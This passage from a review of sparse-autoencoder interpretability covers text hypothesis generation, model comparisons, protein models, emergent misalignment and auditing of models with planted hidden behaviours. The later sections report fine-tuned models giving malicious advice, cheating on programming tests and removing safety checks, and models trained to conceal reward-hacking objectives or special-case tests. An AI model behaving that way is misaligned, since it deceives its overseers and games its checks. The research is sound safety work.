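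Which concepts an SAE misses also depends on its design. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every SAE design makes assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts. When they trained SAEs on synthetic data that broke these assumptions, the SAEs failed to recover the concepts. For example, a TopK SAE with $K = 2$ can have only two latents active on a token, so when three concepts are present, it has to drop one or merge it with another. A concept that is always the weakest of three may never get a latent of its own.

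One of the models Kempf and colleagues studied had extra training that made it assume its user was a woman, so they knew what the methods should find. Neither the SAE method nor the baseline detected this assumption. Both reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers, so their hypotheses could look successful while missing the main change. The researchers later found that the model never stated its assumption in the answers they had collected. Both methods used only those answers, and the researchers think that access to the model's own activations could plausibly have revealed the assumption. They also note that their evaluation can't show whether a method has missed a difference that nobody planted.

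When an outcome is recorded, researchers can partly check whether they are missing concepts. Peng and colleagues discuss the gap between how well a model predicts an outcome from all the available data and how well it predicts from concepts that people have named. They see SAEs as a way to narrow this gap by supplying more concepts. Researchers can also treat any remaining gap as a warning. If a classifier with access to the full text predicts complaints much better than one that uses only the helpline and the other named concepts, the list is probably missing something. The gap doesn't show what is missing, and it can't be used to detect a concept that has no effect on the recorded outcome.

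## Finding patterns in collections of text

Much of the position paper's evidence comes from HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) present in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They designed it for datasets such as headlines with click rates or restaurant reviews with star ratings. It outputs a list of hypotheses in plain English, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks".

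### From headlines to a hypothesis

The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same article by showing each visitor one of them at random. For each article, Movva and colleagues paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates, and the task was to tell which of the two got clicked more often. They used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for validation and 4,400 for the final test. Upworthy sometimes reused a headline, so the researchers kept any headline from appearing in both the training and test pairs.

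1. **Embed the texts.** An OpenAI model turns each headline into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers. An embedding resembles an activation, but a single vector covers the whole text.
2. **Train an SAE on the embeddings.** The researchers trained two small TopK SAEs, one with 256 latents and one with 32, and pooled their latents. The dictionaries can be this small because they only have to cover headlines.
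3. **Select latents.** A logistic regression predicts the winner from the difference in latent strengths between the two headlines. The researchers adjust an L1 penalty until exactly 20 latents remain.
4. **Name them.** GPT-4o sees ten headlines that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the latent on 200 sampled headlines.
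5. **Test the names.** GPT-4o-mini marks which of the held-out headlines fit each description. The SAE plays no part in this step.

One of the 20 latents activated strongly on a headline about people who rescued a hurt dog and found a big surprise, but only weakly on a headline that urged readers to make their next bike ride inspiring. GPT-4o described the difference as a reference to being surprised or shocked.

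To measure how well a concept $C$ predicts an outcome $y$, Movva and colleagues use the separation score, the gap between the average outcome with the concept and without it:

$$S(C) = \left|\, E[y \mid C = 1] - E[y \mid C = 0] \,\right|$$

On the held-out headlines, the surprise concept had a separation score of 0.16 in the direction of more clicks. On its own, it was a weak predictor of the winning headline, with an AUROC of 0.56. It was still significant when the researchers put all 20 concepts into one regression and required a p-value below 0.0025, the usual 0.05 divided by 20.

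Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so differences in click rate come from the headlines and not from who saw them. But something other than the mention of surprise could be attracting the clicks. Headlines that mention surprise may also be vaguer, for example, and the regression accounts only for the other 19 concepts. Testing the effect of surprise itself would take new pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention it.

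The method selects latents but tests descriptions, so it depends on how closely the two match. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart their scores can be. If $Z$ is 1 when the latent is active, then for outcomes between 0 and 1

$$|S(C) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(P(C=0),\, P(Z=0))}$$

In the helpline example from the previous section, precision and recall were both 0.8, and the concept and the latent were each absent from 90% of the answers. Their separation scores could therefore differ by at most 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. The latent's score was 0.39, so the concept's had to be between 0.17 and 0.61, and it was 0.50. The guarantee is of little use for weak predictors. If a latent has a separation score of 0.16, its description needs precision and recall above 84% before the formula rules out a score of zero for the concept. Support for such a hypothesis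 comes from the test on held-out text.

### Fifteen hypotheses against one, three and five

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with a topic model and two methods that rely more heavily on language models. Each method produced 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: the headlines, Yelp restaurant reviews, and speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07, where the outcome was the speaker's party.

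| Method | How it finds hypotheses | Significant, headlines (of 20) | Significant, all datasets (of 60) | Cost, speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Selects and names SAE latents | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | Trains a network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its neurons | 5 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | Groups similar texts into topics and has a language model name them | 1 | 23 | $0.19 |
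| HypoGeniC | Shows a language model labelled examples and asks for hypotheses | 3 | 20 | $11.02 |

The computationally intensive methods have a language model read every training text to score each hypothesis, while an SAE computes all its latents for a text in one step that needs little processing. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers gave NLParam and HypoGeniC only 20,000 of the 114,000 training excerpts from speeches. They argue that this was generous because it was far more than either method's developers had used.

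HypotheSAEs also did well in tests where the correct answer was known. In one test, researchers labelled Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then checked whether each method could recover the topics. HypotheSAEs recovered two exactly, including episodes of *The Simpsons*. Its descriptions of the other three were slightly too broad or too narrow, such as New York State routes instead of roads in the northeastern United States. BERTopic was competitive on this kind of task, and in a similar test with congressional bills, its descriptions matched the true topics better than those from HypotheSAEs.

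NLParam also found that an element of surprise goes with more clicks, with a separation score of 0.14, so finding the surprise hypothesis did not require an SAE. Both NLParam and HypoGeniC found that rhetorical questions go with fewer clicks, which is similar to another HypotheSAEs result. The SAE's advantage was a longer list of significant hypotheses. These included references to photographs and to embarrassing situations, neither of which had a counterpart among the baselines' significant results.

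Part of that advantage may come from the choice of language model. HypoGeniC used its default, GPT-4o-mini, to propose hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to name its latents. Movva and colleagues attribute the weakness of direct prompting to limits on how many examples a language model can read and reason about at once. Those limits have loosened since, so the gap in early 2025 is a poor estimate of the gap now.

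For the speeches, an older baseline was a list of 300 two- and three-word phrases that economists had published to distinguish Republicans from Democrats. Phrase counts alone predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant after controlling for the phrases. The hypotheses are also easier to interpret. The phrase "oil companies" was associated with Democrats, but it doesn't show whether speakers were praising or attacking the companies. The matching hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies.

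A significant hypothesis can still be uninteresting. One of the strongest signs of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which senators use to move business along. Republicans controlled both chambers in those years, so the phrase probably reflects who ran the schedule more than what the party believed.

### Reading any text with one model's SAE

HypotheSAEs needs an outcome and a new dictionary for each dataset. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Nick Jiang, Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues, December 2025; ICML 2026) uses a single ready-made dictionary for every task. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each text, and an SAE from the company Goodfire turns the model's activations into the strengths of 65,536 latents. Max-pooling then keeps each latent's highest strength across the text. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*,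 an earlier post about the project, likens the latents to tags on each text. Researchers can count the tags in two collections and look for the largest differences, whether people or models wrote the texts.

One advantage of a ready-made dictionary is that nobody can have tailored its concepts to the dataset being studied. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies a similar method to social science, treats the SAE's original training on outside text as the step that generates the hypotheses. But Goodfire trained its SAE on chatbot conversations, so it may lack concepts that matter in other text, such as medical records. About 4,000 of its latents also had no description. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire had removed many features related to harmful content, which are among those that someone looking for misbehaviour would most want.

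They first tested the method on differences they already knew. GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones, such as "friendly and personable", and the SAE was used to identify each tone by comparing the rewritten answers with the originals. A second test compared descriptions of films in one genre with descriptions of other films. GPT-5 judged whether the five latents with the largest differences matched the true answer, scoring 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres.

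As a simple baseline, the researchers gave GPT-5 both collections and asked for the main difference in a sentence. It did about as well as the SAE, scoring 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres. The judge was instructed to use the closest match if an answer listed several items, so the SAE apparently had five guesses and GPT-5 had one. These tests show that the SAE can find a large, known difference, but they give no reason to prefer it to a language model.

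### Ten texts in a thousand

The SAE did much better at finding rare combinations. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones from the Pile. The artificial texts combined properties that rarely go together, such as Croatian with many emojis, or the rules of baseball with slang. To find such pairs, the researchers computed for every two latents $i$ and $j$

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

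where $p(i)$ is the share of texts that activate latent $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share that activate both. The score is 0 if two latents occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they only ever occur together. Suppose a Croatian latent and an emoji latent are both active in the same ten texts of 1,000 and nowhere else. Chance predicts that they will share 0.1 texts, but they share ten. The numerator and the denominator both equal $\ln 100$, so the score is 1 even though the pattern covers only 1% of the collection.

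Many high-scoring pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers kept only pairs whose descriptions had little in common. The planted combinations passed both filters. When the researchers gave a language model all 1,000 texts and asked for up to ten correlations, the model found the planted ones in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts.

This is the clearest advantage for SAEs in the study, and it makes sense because counting 1,000 texts exactly is easy for software but hard for a language model that reads them in one go. However, the researchers knew which pairs to look for among those that passed the filters. A dictionary with 61,521 described latents has about 1.9 billion possible pairs, and a user who didn't know the answer would have to pick out the interesting ones from a list of candidates. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this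 takes some manual effort.

They applied the same search to 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts co-occurred with a latent for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline did not find this pattern. Tulu-3's developers had given the sentence as a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the training answers, though it is unclear whether they meant Tulu-3 to pick it up.

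To test whether Tulu-3 had learned the pattern, the researchers wrote new prompts and varied the features that seemed to matter. The model tended to produce the sentence when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It did so even for some programming questions, although the pattern came from maths. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which shares Tulu-3's base model, never produced the sentence. Like the full stops found in the probing study, this was a dataset quirk that nobody had asked about. Here the researchers also showed that a model had learned it.

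### What Grok-4 does more than other models

Jiang and colleagues also compared the answers of xAI's Grok-4 with those of nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. Using the SAE method, they found that Grok-4 more often invited further conversation and asked for missing context. A language-model judge confirmed both differences. Grok-4 offered further help 46.3 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which came second. In one example, a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket before the question, and gave answers for several possible meanings.

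One of the two language-model baselines also found the invitations, with a difference of 46.1 points. It showed Grok-4 acknowledging ambiguity more often too, with a difference of 17.8 points. The SAE method described the behaviour more precisely, but a researcher would have learned much the same thing about Grok-4 from the baseline's list.

The study puts the cost of the SAE method at between a half and an eighth of the baselines' cost. These are the token counts behind that claim:

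| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against many | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| Two models (LLaVA-Next and Vicuna) | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| One model with and without a prompt about testing or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The large saving comes only from comparing many models, because the SAE processes each answer once and the result can be reused, while the baselines must process the answers again for every comparison. In the other two rows, the SAE needs about half as many tokens as the baselines. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because in the first row most of the SAE's tokens went through Llama and most of the baselines' went through Gemini 2.5 Flash, at different prices. The totals also exclude the cost of training the SAE and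 describing its latents, which someone else has already paid if the user has a free dictionary.

### Whether the two comparisons disagree

Two months later, Kempf and colleagues reported that a language-model baseline was competitive with this SAE method. The two groups were not rivals, since Nanda worked on both studies, but they set up the comparison differently:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Kempf and colleagues |
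|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Three of one model against many, three of two sets of answers | Three of two models |
| What the reader model sees | Answers only | Prompts and answers |
| Hypotheses from the SAE | At most 10 | 40, before filtering |
| Clustering baseline | Always ten clusters | Number of clusters depends on the data; drops those with no clear direction |
| Main measure | Difference in frequency | Accuracy and frequency separately, on new prompts |
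| Cost | Tokens reported | Not reported |

The change to what the reader model sees should help the SAE, because an answer such as "Yes, you should do it" means different things after a question about helping a friend and a question about hurting one. The baseline also improved, because it no longer had to fit every difference into ten clusters.

Kempf and colleagues object to the earlier measure because it mixes two things. Let $f$ be the share of prompts on which a hypothesis applies to either answer, and $a$ the share of those on which it points to the right model. A version of the difference in frequency is then

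$$D = f\,(2a - 1)$$

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right gets the same score, 0.1, as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

The choice of measure affects the result. For the model with extra training on risky financial advice, the baseline's hypothesis was that the model gives harmful advice, which was right every time but applied to only 3.4% of prompts. The SAE's hypothesis was that the model presents potentially harmful advice as an overconfident solution, which was right 96.5% of the time and applied to 17.2% of prompts. The baseline is slightly more accurate, but on the combined measure the SAE scores 0.16 and the baseline 0.034. The ranking also depends on which hypotheses one compares, since the baseline's finding about shorter answers scores 0.73.

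The SAE did better than the baseline on the two versions of Gemini, the only pair without deliberately altered behaviour, a difference that is lost in the averages. Its hypotheses pointed to the right model 72.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the baseline's. Neither method's hypotheses were rated very interesting, with average ratings between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5 across the three pairs.

The studies mostly agree on comparisons of two models. Jiang and colleagues also found no clear SAE advantage there, and their SAE's list covered about as many of the distinctive answers as the baselines' lists, or slightly fewer. They wrote that language models remain useful for such cases. They made stronger claims about comparing many models and finding correlations across a large collection, neither of which Kempf and colleagues tested. Those claims still stand against the baselines Jiang and colleagues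 used, but Kempf and colleagues have since improved those baselines. The improved baseline might also narrow the gap when there are ten models to compare.

Later work still uses language models to generate hypotheses. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) has a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and propose a difference, then statistically tests that difference on answers to prompts the model has not seen.

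### A pattern in text and a variable in a model

These studies are about text. In the headline study, the SAE took embeddings from an OpenAI model as input and helped to explain the behaviour of people who visited a website. In the Grok-4 study, the latents belonged to Llama. The SAE would have produced the same latents if a person had typed Grok-4's answers word for word. It can therefore show that the answers contain many requests for context, but not whether Grok-4 has an internal variable for ambiguity or what such a variable would do.

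In the Tulu-3 study, the researchers also changed the prompts and observed the effect on the model's output. The results are evidence that certain features of a prompt cause Tulu-3 to write "I hope it is correct", but they do not show what the model computes in between. It might represent the idea of a problem with several parts, or it might respond to something that usually accompanies one, such as the layout of the question.

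Training the SAE on the model under study removes the mismatch between the model that reads the text and the one that wrote it, but it isn't enough to show what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, gives the example of a latent for confessing past faults that appears in a fine-tuned model and not in the original. This difference doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model relies on the latent, or that the original lacks a representation that could produce confessions. Some such differences are artefacts of how researchers train the dictionaries. To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the model's corresponding activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

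## Unanticipated variables found inside models

OpenAI researchers did make such changes in their study of emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning that Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in early 2025. Betley's group trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to look for what had changed inside the model.

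They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. Every wrong-answer dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching datasets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

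### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The SAE had 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before chat training. Wang and colleagues ran it on the chat model's activations for 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, once before and once after fine-tuning. For each latent they computed

$$\delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

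where $\bar{z}_i$ is the latent's average strength over all tokens except the system prompt. They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most.

A latent's activation can rise for reasons unrelated to misalignment, such as a change in the length or format of the answers. The researchers therefore steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents in turn and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. They then adjusted the steering strength for these 40 so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and ended up with ten latents.

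The strongest of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, had the tenth-largest rise. On web text, it activated most on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and especially to those that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. Its peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with one of 0.93. Several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm.

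Adding the toxic persona direction made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Subtraction is the more informative test because it changes models that training had made misaligned. Adding the direction to the original model also lowered its loss on all the wrong-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct ones, which offers a reason why training might strengthen this latent.

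*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the causal claim during training. Removing a persona direction from the activations throughout a low-rank fine-tune cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. However, steering the model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%.

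Latents that fall can matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined the 1,000 latents that had dropped most. The one with the largest drop is most active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn in a chat. Strengthening it brought every misaligned model below 1% misalignment, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Steering the original model the other way had only a limited ability to cause misalignment.

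### The latent as an early warning

The rise in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. However, Wang and colleagues had chosen the latent partly because its activation rose in nine of those models, which weakens this evidence.

A better test used training sets that mixed right and wrong answers. The latent was already substantially more active when 5% of the answers were wrong, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned responses appeared only when wrong answers reached 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

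The study doesn't compare this warning with one from a linear probe or a difference of means. A simpler signal was available for the code mixtures, where scores on a test for insecure code rose above their baseline before the broader measures of misbehaviour did.

### How unexpected the persona was

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that elicited it and could detect it with an automatic grader, but they did not know which internal variable caused it. The villain is a familiar concept whose relevance was unknown. The researchers did not have to guess that it mattered, because they interpreted the ten latents only after steering had singled them out.

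Reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, is a simpler method that led to the same idea for reasoning models. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers, and its chain of thought sometimes contained references to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT". This method wouldn't work on GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning in this way, and it doesn't provide a direction for steering the model.

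To see how much depended on the 44 prompts, Wang and colleagues ranked the latents again using only examples from the fine-tuning data:

| Latent | Rank with the misalignment prompts | Rank with fine-tuning data only |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
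| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

Someone reading descriptions of the top 100 latents in the second ranking would have seen the four persona latents, but would still have had to recognise that these were the important ones, because the steering step requires a known behaviour to measure. Reading the training data would also have raised suspicion, since the datasets in this test consisted of insecure code and obviously bad advice, some of it cartoonish.

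*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single latent for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. But how much a latent's activation rose did not predict how well it steered. The researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions and looking for themes from the earlier work, such as jailbreaks and sarcasm. In the three models with reported averages, these candidates produced 2.2–4.6% misaligned answers on average, while random latents from the same lists produced 0.2% or less. This is good evidence that such latents have an effect in several models, but weaker evidence for discovery, because the researchers already knew what to look for.

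### Directions found without a dictionary

In the same month as the OpenAI study, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found a direction with similar effects without using an SAE. The direction was the difference between a misaligned model's mean activations on misaligned answers and on aligned ones. Adding it to a normal model made that model misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained models made them less misaligned. The method needs little data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds such a direction from 50 pairs of answers, though it cautions that the direction may also reflect differences in content or style.

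Both methods require a known misbehaviour and examples of it, so the SAE did not need less prior knowledge than the other method. Wang and colleagues write that SAEs let them progress faster than simpler methods did, but they give no figures for the comparison. Nobody has shown that the two directions are the same, since the two groups studied different models. The directions are equivalent only in that both can cause and suppress misalignment.

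The difference of means gives one direction with no description. The SAE gave ten latents that came with readable examples and had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with the "sarcasm and satire" latent did cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" latent and gave more satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, but they had to specify the kinds first.

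A single shared direction may also be too simple a description of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same base model trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is sensitive to small properties of the training data, including the length of the answers.

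*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025) starts from a named trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. A language model turns the trait's description into system prompts that encourage or discourage it, and the vector is the difference in mean activations between the two. Changes along these vectors during fine-tuning tracked changes in the model's behaviour. Someone who suspects that a model has become evil can therefore monitor that trait without a sparse autoencoder. However, the method wouldn't reveal a trait, such as sarcasm, that the user hadn't thought to name.

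### Protein latents and missing labels

Scientific models offer a different test because they may contain variables that no one knows about. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied ESM-2, which learns to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences much as a language model predicts missing words. They trained SAEs on all six layers of its smallest version, expanding each layer from 320 coordinates to 10,240 latents, and compared the latents with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database.

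A latent often responds to a small part of a region that Swiss-Prot labels as a whole. For example, one latent activated on exactly two positions in each of 45 tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. It made no false detections, but it covered only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the latent activated anywhere inside it, which raised recall from 1.1% to 100%.

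With this scoring, up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a label, compared with at most 46 of the original coordinates. Some of that gap comes from the size of the dictionary, since these counts are about 25% of the latents and 14% of the coordinates. The latents also matched more concepts, 143 compared with 15. These matches depend on what ESM-2 had learned. When the researchers shuffled its weights and trained new SAEs, hundreds of latents matched single amino acids, but none matched any of these biological labels.

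All of these latents correspond to something that biologists had already labelled. The possible discoveries are among the apparent errors, where a latent activates on a protein that lacks the expected label. One latent activates at a particular position in the Nudix box, a short sequence motif. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in InterPro, another database, and found a Nudix motif listed there. They confirmed a missing label for the peptidase S1 domain in the same way.

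These checks are independent of the SAE, but they also show that the confirmed findings were not new to science. InterPro confirms only that the motif is somewhere in the protein, so the exact position remains a prediction. A third latent suggested binding sites for a sugar compound and for magnesium in bacterial enzymes whose Swiss-Prot entries list none. This finding might be new, but Simon and Zou write that it needs further work to validate.

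The researchers also tested three latents that respond to glycine, an amino acid, when it recurs at every third position, as it does in collagen. Strengthening these latents at one glycine made ESM-2 more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Strengthening latents for glycine in general changed the prediction only at that position. This confirms that ESM-2 can use a repeating pattern that biologists already knew about.

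Later work shows the same gap between matching known labels and finding something new. In *RumiFold* (2026), 13.7% of the latents for one protein model matched known annotations, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary, but the study included no causal tests. For Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, researchers reported a latent for prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial ones. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, tested that latent on other genomes and found that it worked cleanly on some but was noisy on others. The latent's average score was 0.636 on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier built on Evo 2. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) calls its latents candidate associations because it selected and displayed them on the same data.

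The strongest claim of a new scientific finding comes from the company Goodfire, which studied Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire concluded that the model relied heavily on the length of the fragments. A simple classifier that used only fragment length reached an AUROC of 0.78. According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page, the classifier also works on an independent group of patients. That would be the kind of check the protein study lacks, though Goodfire is reporting on its own work. Goodfire credits its "interpretability methods", a term that covers much more than SAEs, so the result can't be counted as a success for SAEs in particular.

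### Rhymes, and the neurons themselves

The rhyme-planning result that Peng and colleagues cite has firmer causal support. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They had expected the model to improvise until it reached the rhyme, but a representation of "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line. Suppressing it led the model to end the second line with "habit", and inserting a representation of "green" led it to end with "green". The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder and did not test whether a simpler method would have revealed the plan.

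A 2026 study suggests that a dictionary may not always be necessary for this kind of work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, the small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. Their main task was choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are" to agree with a subject. To test a circuit $C$, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb:

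$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average preference for the right verb, $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component averaged out. If the preference is 5 in the whole model, 0 with everything averaged out and 4.8 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.96.

In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 neurons achieved near-perfect faithfulness, making them about as small as circuits built from SAE latents. Arora and colleagues used the hidden neurons inside the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. This gave circuits about 100 times smaller than using the blocks' outputs, as earlier comparisons had done. The researchers suggest this is because each hidden neuron passes through its own nonlinear step, which makes concepts more likely to align with single neurons.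 They also used a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

This casts some doubt on the baseline in the protein study. Simon and Zou's "neurons" were coordinates of each layer's output, not hidden neurons, so ESM-2 might contain more readable neurons than their count of 46 suggests. However, a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable, and subject-verb agreement is a behaviour the researchers had chosen in advance. Arora and colleagues did reproduce another result from Lindsey's group, in which a model works out a state's capital from the name of a city in that state. They found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step, the state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. They did not attempt the rhyme case.

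### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Researchers had already found unfamiliar concepts inside a model without using an SAE. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They knew it played better than any person, but not which ideas made it better.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" took its contrasting examples from AlphaZero's own search, so nobody had to name a concept or label a position. For a given position, it compared the line of play that the search preferred with weaker lines the search had considered, and looked for a sparse direction in the activations that separated the two. It then kept only the directions that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, and discarded those that people already seemed to know, based on a comparison with human games.

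To check the concepts, the researchers had four top grandmasters solve chess puzzles unaided, study AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and then solve new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first. They had learned from examples alone, so the method didn't require anyone to describe the concepts in words. But the study had only four players and no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

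## Finding hidden behaviours planted in language models

Nobody knows how many of AlphaZero's ideas the chess study missed, because no complete list of them exists. Researchers who study how to audit language models avoid this problem by training a behaviour into a model, which they call a model organism, and giving it to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is. A judge who knows the answer can then count the investigators' successes and failures.

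In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues used this design for an auditing game with human teams. They trained a model to pursue high scores from its reward model and to conceal this objective. A reward model is an automatic scorer that stands in for human judges during training, and a language model can learn to exploit its systematic errors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams succeeded by inspecting the latents that activated.

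This is encouraging for SAEs, but a game with one model and four teams can't show whether the other techniques would have been enough. Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Marks and colleagues also used a method that needs no access to activations. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, on the theory that it had learned to conceal its objective only when writing as the assistant.

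### An automated investigator and 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model and planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. One version always flatters the user. Another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. A third responds to impossible programming problems with code that only produces the answers the tests expect.

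The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to train the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train it on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who discover the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4, then use a system prompt that identified it as PRISM-4. Many of the resulting models disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The weaker method used only examples of answers that didn't disclose the behaviour, while the stronger one, KTO, also penalised answers that did. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two methods of preventing disclosure produced 56 models.

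The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and write system prompts for it, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. Another language model then judged whether any guess captured the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target model with each tool, so every overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

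| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
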